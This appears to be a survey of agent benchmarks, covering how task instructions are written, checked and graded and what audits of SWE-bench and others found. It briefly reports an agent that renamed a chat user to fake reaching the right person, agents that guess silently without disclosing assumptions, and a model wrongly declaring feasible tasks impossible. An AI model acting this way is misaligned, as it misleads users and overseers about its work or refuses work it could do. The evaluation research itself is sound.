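# Benchmarks for tool-using language-model agents and the assumption that instructions are well specified

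## What makes an agent's task well specified

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It might query a database, run a shell command or place an order through a shop's programming interface. It reads each result and chooses the next call until it judges the task finished. Researchers and developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each result. Most of these benchmarks give the agent a complete and correct instruction at the start. Users do not reliably write such instructions, so it is unclear how well the scores predict agents' performance for them. Studying this properly first requires a definition of a complete instruction.

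An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and controls when the model stops. Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that any test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. This matters here because the harness can determine whether the model can ask the user a question.

### The parts of a task

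A benchmark task has an instruction, a starting state, a set of tools and a grader. In the retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, the starting state is a shop database with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, including one that returns items from a delivered order. The grader compares the database at the end of the run with the one a correct run would leave, and also checks the agent's messages for certain facts. With graders of this kind, the agent's own account of its work mostly doesn't affect the grade. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists.

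Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, give a compact formal description. Their benchmark runs on nine simulated everyday apps, among them a shop, an email client and a music service, and they write a task as (I, S₀, E, K):

- I is the instruction in ordinary language.
- S₀ is the starting state of the environment.
- E is the evaluation function, that is, the grader.
- K is the knowledge that only the user holds, which the agent can get only by asking. Chen and colleagues store it as pairs of questions and answers.

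An ordinary benchmark task, in which the agent works without a user, has K = ∅. I and S₀ contain everything the agent needs, which is the core of what makes a task well specified.

However, K = ∅ records what the task's author believes, and the author can be wrong about E. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for the script at one particular path. No user holds the missing path, so K is empty, yet an agent can do everything the instruction asks and still fail. It is therefore safer to call a task well specified if its instruction and environment together contain everything the agent needs to reach the result the grader checks for. As a practical test, Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts in the field would independently agree on whether an attempt passes.

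### One request and five faults

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a request to return a shirt. "Return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" is a complete instruction, but "Return the shirt I bought last week" is incomplete if the user's account contains two shirts from that week. Small changes to the request or the account can turn this example into an illustration of each of the main faults.

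| Fault | Meaning | Request | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Instruction and environment suffice | Return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15 | The account contains one such shirt |
| Ambiguity | Several reasonable readings lead to different results | Return the shirt I bought last week | The account contains a Nike shirt from January 15 and a linen shirt from January 17 |
| Missing information | A needed fact stands nowhere the agent can look | Exchange the Nike shirt for one in my brother's size | No record of the brother's size exists |
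| Conflicting information | Two statements cannot both hold, and nothing shows which has authority | Return the Nike shirt. Don't return anything from January | The user bought the shirt on January 15 |
| False premise | The user is mistaken about how things stand | Return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15 | The user bought the Nike shirt on January 12 and the linen shirt on January 15 |
| Infeasible request | The tools and data do not allow the request as stated | Exchange the Nike shirt for a larger one | Every larger size is out of stock |

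A task with ambiguity or missing information is *underspecified*, meaning it lacks something needed to determine the intended result. The other three faults arise when the user's instructions, however detailed, contradict each other or conflict with the actual circumstances.

These categories overlap. In the false-premise row, each shirt matches half of the description, so an agent could also treat the request as ambiguous. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, sort gaps into missing, ambiguous and contradictory information. One of their contradictory cases, a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern California ones, could also be a plain mistake about geography. Chen and colleagues file mistaken beliefs under infeasible goals, as when a user wants the ticket for last weekend's flight to Tokyo but the flight is this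 weekend. One way to separate mistaken beliefs from infeasible goals is to ask whether the user would still want the same thing after learning the facts. The traveller would still want the ticket to Tokyo, but the owner of the shirt would have to want something else, perhaps a refund.

Chen and colleagues also count a case in which the request has no fault. A user tells the agent to check back if a price has gone up, and it has. The agent knows exactly what to buy, but K is not empty because it contains the user's approval or refusal.

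### Completeness belongs to instruction and environment together

If the linen shirt were not in the account, "Return the shirt I bought last week" would refer to only one item, which the agent could find by checking the order history once. The task would then be well specified, even though the instruction had not changed. Conversely, adding a second Nike shirt to the January 15 order would make the supposedly complete instruction ambiguous.

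A reader can't tell whether a task is fully specified from its instruction alone. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the relevant information may be in the request, in general guidance to the agent, in a tool's description or in what a tool returns. An agent can find some missing information by inspecting its environment. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate each piece of information that might be deleted from an instruction by how easily an agent could recover it. The name of an input file gets a middling score because the agent can list the folder and probably identify the file, while the name the user wants for an output file gets zero.

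Other gaps become apparent only when the agent investigates. The shirt request seems complete until the agent opens the order history and finds two shirts. Trinh and colleagues build their whole benchmark around such gaps, which the agent discovers one at a time as it explores a codebase or a database.

Sometimes an agent cannot detect that a detail is missing from its instruction. Pu and colleagues give the example of shortening "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users". The shorter instruction is complete but describes a different task, so an agent that follows it faithfully will fail a grader written for the longer one. They rightly filter out such cases, because these failures don't measure the agent's judgment.

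### Two ways to sort the faults

Researchers who study these faults on purpose have sorted them in two main ways. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, start from what is wrong with the message. They lean on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant, truthful, sufficiently informative and clear, and on J. L. Austin, who observed that an utterance such as an order only works if the circumstances are right for it. They distinguish four flaws:

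- A flaw of intention hides what the user is after, and offends against relevance.
- A flaw of premise rests on something false or impossible. It offends against truthfulness, and against Austin's requirement that the circumstances be right.
- A flaw of parameter leaves out a value the tool needs or buries it in distracting detail, and so offends against the expectation of sufficient information. "How many times did Brazil score during the game on November 6th?" loses its date.
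- A flaw of expression is unclear wording. A question about records whose method is "decision" turns into one about "deciding methods".

The scheme is less clear in practice than in theory. One of its examples of a flawed intention opens with chat about the stock market, then clearly asks how many nations won no silver medals. That question is still well specified. The example tests whether the agent gets distracted, which is worth knowing but is a separate problem from an unclear goal.

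Pu and colleagues instead classify missing information by its purpose. They looked at 33 office tasks from an existing benchmark, noted which missing details made agents fail or diverge, and sorted those details into four groups. A *goal* is what to produce ("Write the summary" leaves out the audience and length). A *constraint* is a rule or threshold ("List top customers" could mean by revenue or by number of orders). An *input* is where the material comes from ("Use the latest dataset"). *Context* is background that insiders take for granted ("Send the report to the team").

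The two schemes can classify the same flaw differently. Bao and colleagues class the missing date in the question about Brazil as a flaw of parameter. Pu and colleagues could call the date a constraint, because it limits the time range, or an input, because it identifies the match. The first scheme is the better guide to repair because its categories indicate the fix: asking for a missing value, choosing between readings of an unclear phrase, or correcting a false premise. The second is more useful to someone writing an instruction, since it works as a checklist of what to include. It is also narrower, because Pu and colleagues deliberately leave out conflicting statements and requests with several valid interpretations, and a scheme built on deletion has no natural place for a false belief.

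Huang and colleagues write six faulty versions of every task. In each version, the information in one of three roles (goal, context or constraint, with inputs counted as context) is either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for instance, the ambiguous goal is to give "a suitable summary" instead of a line count, while the version with a missing goal names the file but leaves out what to do with it.

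Bao and colleagues use the term *Oracle Assumption* for the presumption that a user's instructions are factually accurate, unambiguous and complete, and they argue that most agent benchmarks rely on it implicitly. The assumption is a useful simplification because, when instructions meet these conditions, a failure can be attributed to the agent. It becomes a problem when readers take the resulting score as a forecast of how the agent will perform for users whose instructions do not meet them.

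To measure the effect of a fault, researchers need a comparison, normally the *full-information condition*, a version of the same task in which the agent receives everything it needs at the start. Huang and colleagues call this condition "Full", and Bao and colleagues call it "Oracle".

### What an agent can do about a gap

An agent faced with two shirts has roughly five options. It can look for the answer, perhaps in an email where the user complained about the fit of the Nike one. It can ask the user a *clarification question*, which requests information the agent lacks for the task. It can pick a shirt, proceed, and say what it assumed. It can pick one without mentioning the assumption, which is a *silent guess*. Or it can stop and report that it cannot continue.

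Agents can ask for help in several ways. Bao and colleagues give their agents separate actions for requesting a missing value, offering a choice between readings, proposing an alternative and confirming a risky step, and another for reporting an obstacle. In a benchmark, the reply usually comes from a *simulated user*, a program that plays the person who made the request and is most often another language model. Chen and colleagues restrict their simulated user to the contents of K. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user tells it to work out the answer itself.

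Chen and colleagues distinguish silent guesses in which the agent never notices the gap from those in which it notices and invents something to fill it. A grader that checks only the final state cannot tell either kind from an assumption the agent disclosed or an answer it got by asking. Trinh and colleagues' main complaint about existing benchmarks is that an agent that guesses correctly by luck gets the same score as one that made sure. A grader that looks only for a completed exchange will also fail an agent that sensibly stops to tell the user the shop has no larger shirt.

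### Counting successes over repeated runs

Agents' behaviour varies between runs, so benchmarks often repeat each task and report one of two measures. *pass@k* is the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the share it solves in all k attempts. pass@k comes from code generation, where tests can pick out one good program among several bad ones. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the same request has to succeed every time.

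An agent's chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (pass@3) can be much higher than its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs on a task, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Huang and colleagues compare two agents with the same average success rate. One solves every task exactly once in three runs, so its pass@3 is 100% and its pass^3 is zero. The other solves a third of the tasks every time and the rest never, so both measures are 33%.

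Researchers estimate pass^k and pass@k from n runs of a task, of which c succeed. For each task, pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each is then averaged over the tasks. With four runs and three successes, there are six pairs of runs. Three pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%, and every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

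An agent that guesses can score very differently on pass@3 and pass^3. Suppose it picks one of the two shirts independently at random in each run. It will return the right one at least once in three runs with probability 7/8, so it looks competent on pass@3. It will return the right one all three times with probability only 1/8, so it does poorly on pass^3. Pu and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues both report pass@3, although Trinh and colleagues guard against lucky guesses by accepting only gaps with too many possible answers to guess. An agent that always picks the first shirt on the list without asking can do well even on pass^3. If that shirt happens to be the Nike one, the agent scores 100% on both measures.

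## How widely used benchmarks write and check their tasks

Whether a benchmark's tasks are well specified depends on how people wrote the instructions and whether anyone checked that a reader could follow them to the expected result. The main benchmarks differ a good deal in how hard their designers looked for unclear wording, and a few deliberately include faulty requests.

### Who writes the instructions

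In most of these benchmarks, the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, sometimes with hired help. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for general assistants that can browse the web and read files. The researchers wrote the first questions and gave them to paid annotators as examples for the rest. One question asks for the "enrollment count of the clinical trial on H. pylori in acne vulgaris patients". To rule out any answer other than the expected one, 90, it gives the months of the trial and names the NIH website as the source.

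For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's back office, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to carry out there. They wanted requests that were high-level, took more than one or two actions and showed some creativity. A typical request is "Compare walking and driving time from AMC Waterfront to Randyland". It reads like something a person would type, and it leaves the form of the answer open. They created the tasks by filling in 241 templates in several ways, so one vague phrase in a template affects more than three tasks on average.

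*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for agents that operate an ordinary Ubuntu desktop with mouse and keyboard. Many are based on real people's problems, drawn from question forums, video tips and online courses, but the researchers wrote the instructions and prepared the files themselves.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues, in which developers and users report faults in software projects. The agent has to produce a patch, a change to the code that resolves the issue. SWE-bench Pro, which Trinh and colleagues use as source material, does the same with large codebases in four programming languages. People write such issues for a project's maintainers, who know the code and can reply with questions, whereas an agent given the same text in a benchmark can't ask any.

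Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) invented a small software firm for *TheAgentCompany* and wrote 175 tasks for its staff, drawing partly on a US Department of Labor database of occupations. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours on this, or roughly 17 hours per task.

Two other benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to find and call external tools. Human experts wrote 1,000 requests for *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to find chains of tools in which one tool's output could serve as another's input, and to write a task around each chain. Tasks made this way start from what the tools can do, so they may produce results that nobody has ever needed. An automatic filter required a score of 9 out of 10 for solvability but only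 5 for practical usefulness. People then inspected the tasks that passed.

### Solvable tasks and clear tasks

Designers often check that a task can be solved, which is easier than checking that its instruction is clear. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the format of Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks. Each task has an instruction, a sealed software environment, a suite of tests and a reference solution. The reference solution proves that the tests can be passed, but not that someone working from the instruction would pass them, because the person who wrote the solution may also know the tests. In Anthropic's example, where the tests expect a script at a file path the instruction doesn't state, a reference solution could save the script at that path and pass.

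Several other checks have the same limit. Bandi and colleagues had an expert carry out a reference sequence of tool calls for every task. Xu and colleagues required a screenshot showing that a successful run gets full marks. These checks catch broken environments and graders, but they don't show that a task's wording has only one reasonable reading.

Mialon and colleagues ran a more demanding check, in which two new annotators answered each GAIA question independently and the question passed only if both reached the original author's answer. Only 68% of the questions passed as written, even though they were meant to have exactly one answer. The researchers repaired or removed the rest, and some of the repairs may have concerned wrong answers rather than unclear wording. The ambiguities were often hard for the author to see. For example, a question could be ambiguous because it relied on a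 web page that had changed, with no version specified.

WebArena also had two people answer each information-seeking question, but a third person settled any disagreement. Although this produces an answer key, it leaves the ambiguity in the benchmark if the first two people disagreed because the question had two readings. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark modelled on WebArena, reports that vague instructions in the original often led graders to mark reasonable answers as failures. Later audits have found similar faults in other benchmarks.

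For OSWorld, two authors who had not written a task reviewed it for feasibility and ambiguity. Once the set-up and grading script were ready, two people who had not worked on the task tried to complete it and reported any unclear instructions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that OSWorld has no automated procedure for verifying that its 369 set-ups are feasible and coherent, so their quality depends on this manual work. Xie and colleagues themselves expected that more manual checking would reveal further grading errors.

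For *TerminalWorld* (2026), a collection of 1,530 command-line tasks, human reviewers checked a subset of the tasks to make sure that each instruction states every constraint the tests enforce. This check would catch the missing file path directly. It probably takes the least work of the checks that address clarity, because the reviewer only has to compare the instruction with the tests.

MCP-Atlas has five layers of quality control. Four cover the reference sequence, correctness and solvability, leaked tool names, and the completeness of the answer key. The fifth is a random audit. The reviewers may well have noticed unclear prompts, but no layer requires a second person to answer from the prompt alone.

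To build DRIFT-BENCH, Bao and colleagues took tasks from two older benchmarks and checked whether models could solve them. The tasks came from AgentBench, which puts agents in closed environments such as a Unix shell or a database, and from StableToolBench, a successor to ToolBench, which gathers thousands of web programming interfaces. They ran three moderately capable models on each task and kept it only if at least two succeeded. With the original instructions, the best of the seven models they then tested still failed about 8% of the remaining shell and database tasks and 15% of the remaining web-interface tasks. The filter removes hopeless tasks, but a vague instruction can still pass it if the models happen to read the instruction in the same way.

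### Whom the agent can ask

In most of these benchmarks, the agent has no one to ask for clarification. OSWorld lets the agent use the mouse and keyboard, wait, declare the task finished or declare it infeasible, but gives it no action for asking the user a question. In their comparison of benchmarks, Xu and colleagues also list WebArena, SWE-bench and AppWorld (the simulated apps behind AppWorld-UL) as offering no one to interact with. In τ-bench and BFCL, by contrast, the request emerges over several turns.

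This makes the test harness narrower than some products. Trinh and colleagues point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for asking the user questions, and that its competitors Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. A benchmark score may therefore come from testing an agent without one of the abilities it has in normal use.

TheAgentCompany is a partial exception. Its agents can message simulated co-workers, each played by a language model with a written profile, and 41 of the tasks involve them. Xu and colleagues aimed for instructions that a human worker could carry out without going back to the user, though the worker might have to consult co-workers. In one task, the agent fills in a section of a US tax form from company records and is instructed to "Contact the finance director (David Wong)" on the company's chat system "for ambiguous questions".

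This task is well specified by the definition used here, even though the files don't contain every answer. The finance director is part of the environment, and the agent can reach him just as it can open a file. The instruction also points out the ambiguity and names the person who can resolve it. The task therefore tests whether an agent follows an instruction to ask, and the agent doesn't have to notice on its own that it should. An agent can still fail to reach the right person. In another task, an agent couldn't find the person it needed on the chat system, so it renamed a different user to match the name it was looking for.

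### What the graders accept

GAIA's grader compares a short answer with the stored one after minor adjustments for format, and ignores how the agent reached it. WebArena requires some answers to match exactly and others to contain certain phrases, and for the rest a language model judges whether the meaning is the same. The phrase check, at least as Zhou and colleagues define it, has a loophole, because an agent that lists several customers passes as long as the right one is among them. For tasks that change something, a program inspects the website. For example, if the task is to post a question in a forum, the program checks that the post is in the right forum and contains the right words.

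OSWorld has 134 different checking functions for its 369 tasks. One checks the browser's stored data to see whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies. SWE-bench runs tests on the agent's patch. Graders like these accept any steps that produce the required result, which is an advantage over older methods that compared the agent's steps with a reference sequence. But if a request has two reasonable readings with different results, the grader usually accepts only one.

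Other graders give partial credit. In MCP-Atlas, each task has a list of facts, 4.7 on average, that the answer should contain. A language model scores each fact 1, 0.5 or 0, and the agent passes if the mean is at least 0.75. An agent that supplies three facts out of four therefore passes, even if it missed the fourth because it misread part of the request.

TheAgentCompany divides each task into checkpoints worth a number of points. The partial score is

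0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent with four points out of eight gets 0.25. Some checkpoints concern the work and others concern conduct, such as whether the agent contacted the right colleague.

MCP-Bench combines automatic checks on the tool calls with a language model that rates the result, the choice of tools and the planning.

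| Benchmark | Who wrote the instructions | Main check on the tasks | Whom the agent can ask | What the grader examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Researchers and paid annotators | Two new people answer every question | Nobody | One short answer |
| WebArena | Researchers | Two people answer each information question, and a third settles disagreements | Nobody | The answer or the state of the website |
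| OSWorld | Researchers, often from forum posts and tutorials | Two people review each task and two attempt it | Nobody | The state of the computer |
| TheAgentCompany | Researchers and professionals in the relevant jobs | Proof that full marks are possible, then manual review | Simulated colleagues | Checkpoints |
| MCP-Bench | A language model | Automatic filter, then human inspection | Nobody | Tool calls, plus a model's ratings |
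| MCP-Atlas | Experts | Reference solution, expert review and random audit | Nobody | A list of facts, with a pass mark of 75% |

### Faulty requests in the standard benchmarks

Bao and colleagues compare their benchmark with earlier ones in a table that lists the kinds of faulty input each contains. They list none for ToolBench, AgentBench, StableToolBench, WebArena and GAIA, and they mark all five as lacking clarification and simulated users.

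The entry for WebArena is wrong by Bao and colleagues' own definition. Their category of flawed premises includes requests whose preconditions cannot hold, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately wrote such requests for WebArena. One is "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop", but the shop's website doesn't list one. The expected response is "N/A" or an equivalent. The success rates that Zhou and colleagues report for achievable and unachievable tasks imply that 36 tasks, about 4% of the benchmark, are unachievable.

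GAIA's cross is fair, since its designers did all they could to remove ambiguous questions. Bao and colleagues treat StableToolBench and AgentBench as sources of clean tasks and insert faults into them, which fits the crosses for the other three benchmarks. But a cross in this column can mean only that the designers planted no faults, not that the tasks have no accidental ones. Bao and colleagues also filter tasks for solvability, which suggests that they didn't assume the originals were free of faults.

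OSWorld, which isn't in the table, is a second exception. Thirty of its 369 tasks are infeasible. They come from real users' questions about features that the software had dropped or never had, so their false premises about what a program can do arose naturally. An agent gets full marks on these tasks by declaring them infeasible.

WebArena and OSWorld deliberately include some faulty instructions, so it is not quite true that standard benchmarks assume faultless ones. These faulty instructions are requests that nobody could fulfil, and the right response is to stop. Neither benchmark deliberately includes requests that the agent could fulfil after asking a question.

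Impossible tasks are also hard to weight correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 with and without a sentence telling it to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With the sentence, it recognised 78% of the impossible tasks, compared with 44% without, but it also wrongly declared more than half of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing the sentence raised the overall success rate from 11.7% to 14.4%, because feasible tasks make up about 96% of the benchmark. Those scores are long out of date, but a developer who tunes a harness for the highest total can still gain by making the agent less willing to stop.

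OSWorld had the opposite problem when agents were weak. An agent that immediately declared every task infeasible would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024. Neither problem is visible in a single total score, so it makes sense to report results on infeasible tasks separately, as Zhou and colleagues did.

### Newer benchmarks with vaguer requests

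Some newer benchmarks use vague requests on purpose. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work for specifying which tools an agent should use or which steps it should take, and say agents should face "fuzzy" instructions. They generated each task for MCP-Bench, then had a model rewrite it in conversational language without the tool names and steps.

The rewriting mostly removes information about the method. In one of the rewritten tasks, a user wants a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. The request is chatty, but it specifies the three closest parks by driving time, a warning for any day with more than a 50% chance of rain, and hotels within 20 km. The agent can work out which map, weather and park tools to use from their descriptions. Leaving out a tool's name makes a task harder without making it underspecified, as long as the desired result is clear.

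Some of the requests do leave the result open. The same user wants to visit "a few of the best parks", and another wants the five "most influential" recent papers on a type of skin cancer, without saying how to measure influence. The agent has nobody to ask, so it must choose. The model that grades the answer is given the original, more concrete version of the task, which the agent never receives. Wang and colleagues require the rewriting to keep every number and concrete parameter in fields that need precise inputs, such as scientific computing. If the rewriting dropped a requirement from a task in another field, the grading model could mark the agent down for not meeting it.

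MCP-Atlas applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its prompts don't name any server, tool or parameter. Each task gives the agent 6 to 37 tools. The agent needs 2 to 8 of them, and the rest are plausible distractors. This seriously tests whether the agent can find the right tools. Bandi and colleagues leave multi-turn clarification to future work, and Xu and colleagues suggest vaguer goals as a future extension of TheAgentCompany.

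Toolathlon, another benchmark built on MCP, has 108 tasks and uses dedicated scripts to verify results in live software. Bandi and colleagues argue that the work of writing tasks and verifiers by hand keeps benchmarks of this type below 250 tasks. Designers hesitate to include requests with several acceptable results because each verifier would take even more work to write, as its author would have to anticipate all of those results.

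### The case for complete instructions

Mialon and colleagues openly discuss GAIA's reliance on well-specified questions, so the charge that benchmarks adopt the Oracle Assumption implicitly isn't quite fair to GAIA. They concede that some questions are so detailed that they seem unnatural. They also expect that a real user would ask an underspecified question, and that a useful assistant would then cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. They left this out because it is difficult to grade factually.

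Benchmark designers have good reasons to write questions with one correct answer. A simple program can grade them quickly and without dispute. Vague questions make the grader unreliable, a criticism *WebChoreArena* makes of WebArena. A language model judge can handle varied wording, but it adds uncertainty. When Bandi and colleagues had three models grade the same answers, each agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge, and some agents near the top changed rank.

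Complete instructions also make runs easier to repeat, because every agent gets only the same text. If a benchmark includes a simulated user who answers questions, agents that ask different things receive different information, and the program that plays the user can make mistakes. Xu et al. found only one faulty conversation when they examined the 41 tasks with simulated colleagues, so such mistakes may be manageable. But those colleagues have fixed roles and the instruction can say whom to contact, which makes them easier to simulate than a user with a vague request.

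The most important reason to specify tasks clearly is that researchers can then blame failures on the agent or its harness. Bandi and colleagues rely on this when they classify about 6,900 failures on MCP-Atlas and attribute 15% of them to misunderstanding the task. That diagnosis depends on clear prompts, because an agent that picks the unintended one of two reasonable readings would also look as if it had misunderstood.

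Researchers who question the assumption that instructions are well specified also need complete instructions for their full-information condition. Trinh and colleagues make sure that leading models can usually solve a task with all the information supplied before they remove any of it. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an agent failed because it didn't ask for the missing information or because it couldn't do the task anyway.

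### The lucky-guess objection

The main objection to this style of grading, from Trinh and colleagues, is that a lucky guess scores the same as a checked answer. The scores therefore leave out a difference that users would care about, but this doesn't show that they are wrong, because a task with complete instructions leaves nothing to guess.

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of well-specified requests, but when a request is unclear, one asks the user and the other picks an option at random. They would score the same on a benchmark whose instructions are all complete. If one real request in five leaves two options open, and users answer questions correctly, the agent that asks still succeeds 90% of the time. The agent that guesses succeeds 81% of the time, because it picks the wrong option on half of the unclear requests. Its wrong guesses may also leave some users with the wrong order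 or a deleted file, and the success rate doesn't measure the severity of those errors.

The objection is stronger for benchmarks with accidental gaps. On these, an agent that guesses sometimes gets full marks, while one that stops to ask gets no reply and fails. Developers who train or select agents on these scores will favour guessing. Trinh and colleagues also name silent, confident errors as a key cause of the failure rate of over 90% reported for company trials of agents. A comparison of benchmark designs can't establish this much bigger claim, since company trials can fail for many reasons.

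They also overstate their case against TheAgentCompany, which they list among evaluations that make it impossible to tell guessing from asking. In its tax-form task, correct answers are worth five points and contacting the finance director is worth three. An agent that guessed the ambiguous answers correctly would earn five of the eight points and a partial score of 0.31, while one that also asked would score 1. The scores therefore distinguish guessing from asking, but only after the instruction has told the agent to ask. None of these benchmarks' designers describe giving credit to an agent that notices, without a hint, that a request has two readings and checks which one the user meant.

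## Audits that found unclear instructions in existing benchmarks

Several teams have checked whether a capable agent could pass the tasks in published benchmarks by following the instructions. They found faults in SWE-bench and both of its main successors, and in τ-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. Only some of these faults are unclear instructions, and many of the published percentages combine unclear instructions with other problems.

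### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved GitHub issue in an open-source Python project. The developers fixed the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that contained both new code and tests for it. The agent receives the issue text as its instruction, along with the project's code, but never sees the tests, which are used to grade its patch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the patch must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, as well as older tests that check whether other features still work.

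The developer wrote those tests to check one solution, sometimes after discussing it with colleagues, so the tests can depend on decisions made after the issue was written.

OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a text-processing function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it. The user's issue report links to the relevant lines of code and ends with "Is there anything I am missing?"

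An agent that treats this as a bug has at least three reasonable repairs: make the setting work, remove it, or keep it for now and warn users that it will be removed. The maintainers chose the warning. The hidden test uses the setting and checks for a message stating that `copy` is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and will be removed in version 0.24. The message has to match wording the maintainers agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't read.

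An agent that made the setting work would fail this test, and so would one that correctly guessed the maintainers' plan but phrased the warning differently. The task has two faults that need separate fixes. The issue doesn't say that the maintainers want a deprecation warning, and the test accepts only one exact wording of it.

### The 2024 annotation

OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers per task. Each developer gave the task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how underspecified the issue was and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Ratings of 2 and 3 counted as severe, and OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a severe rating.

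Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issues and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other major faults and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. At least 31.1% of the tasks (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3), or about four in five of the underspecified ones, therefore had both faults. The overlap may be so large partly because a gap in an issue is easier to notice when a test depends on the missing detail.

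The 38.3% is probably an overestimate, and OpenAI calls the filter overzealous. If each of the three reviewers independently gave a severe rating to one in ten sound tasks by mistake, the rule would remove 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the sound tasks. The reviewers also weren't necessarily experts in the projects, so a maintainer might have understood some of the issues they found vague.

The filter roughly doubled the score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, using the best harness tested on each. The new set contains a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. This suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

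### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

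- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue didn't state. In a task from pylint, a code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another one fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue left out. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three. The agent receives only one of them. Its instruction is clear but describes a smaller task than the one the tests check.
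- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI selected these tasks because they were hard for a model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. All 82 had passed the 2024 review, which used three developers per task and a strict removal rule.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's problems or solutions. Contamination is especially misleading when an instruction lacks a necessary detail, because a pass is then better evidence that the model has seen the answer than that it can program. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around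 Django 4.1.

### SWE-bench Pro's added requirements

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing details. Each of their 1,865 tasks has a problem statement and a list of requirements. Tasks that need new functions or classes may also include an interface that gives the names the tests use. People wrote the requirements with the tests in view, so if a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements include it.

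In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements name the files to change and several of the functions involved. They also specify that if Google returns more than one match for a book, the software must log a warning and skip the book. Deng and colleagues say that this setting tests whether agents can implement a detailed request, not whether they can resolve ambiguity.

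Deng and colleagues also ran two models with the problem statement alone. GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid alternatives. That is plausible, but the requirements also tell the agent where to work and break a large job into parts, which could improve the code itself. The success rates don't show how much each effect contributed.

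*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audits 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, drawing on analysis by Anthropic's model Claude. It reports that the requirements often include details that no test checks, and that many tests barely check the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after its own audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example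 where the instruction asks for a single space and the hidden test expects two.

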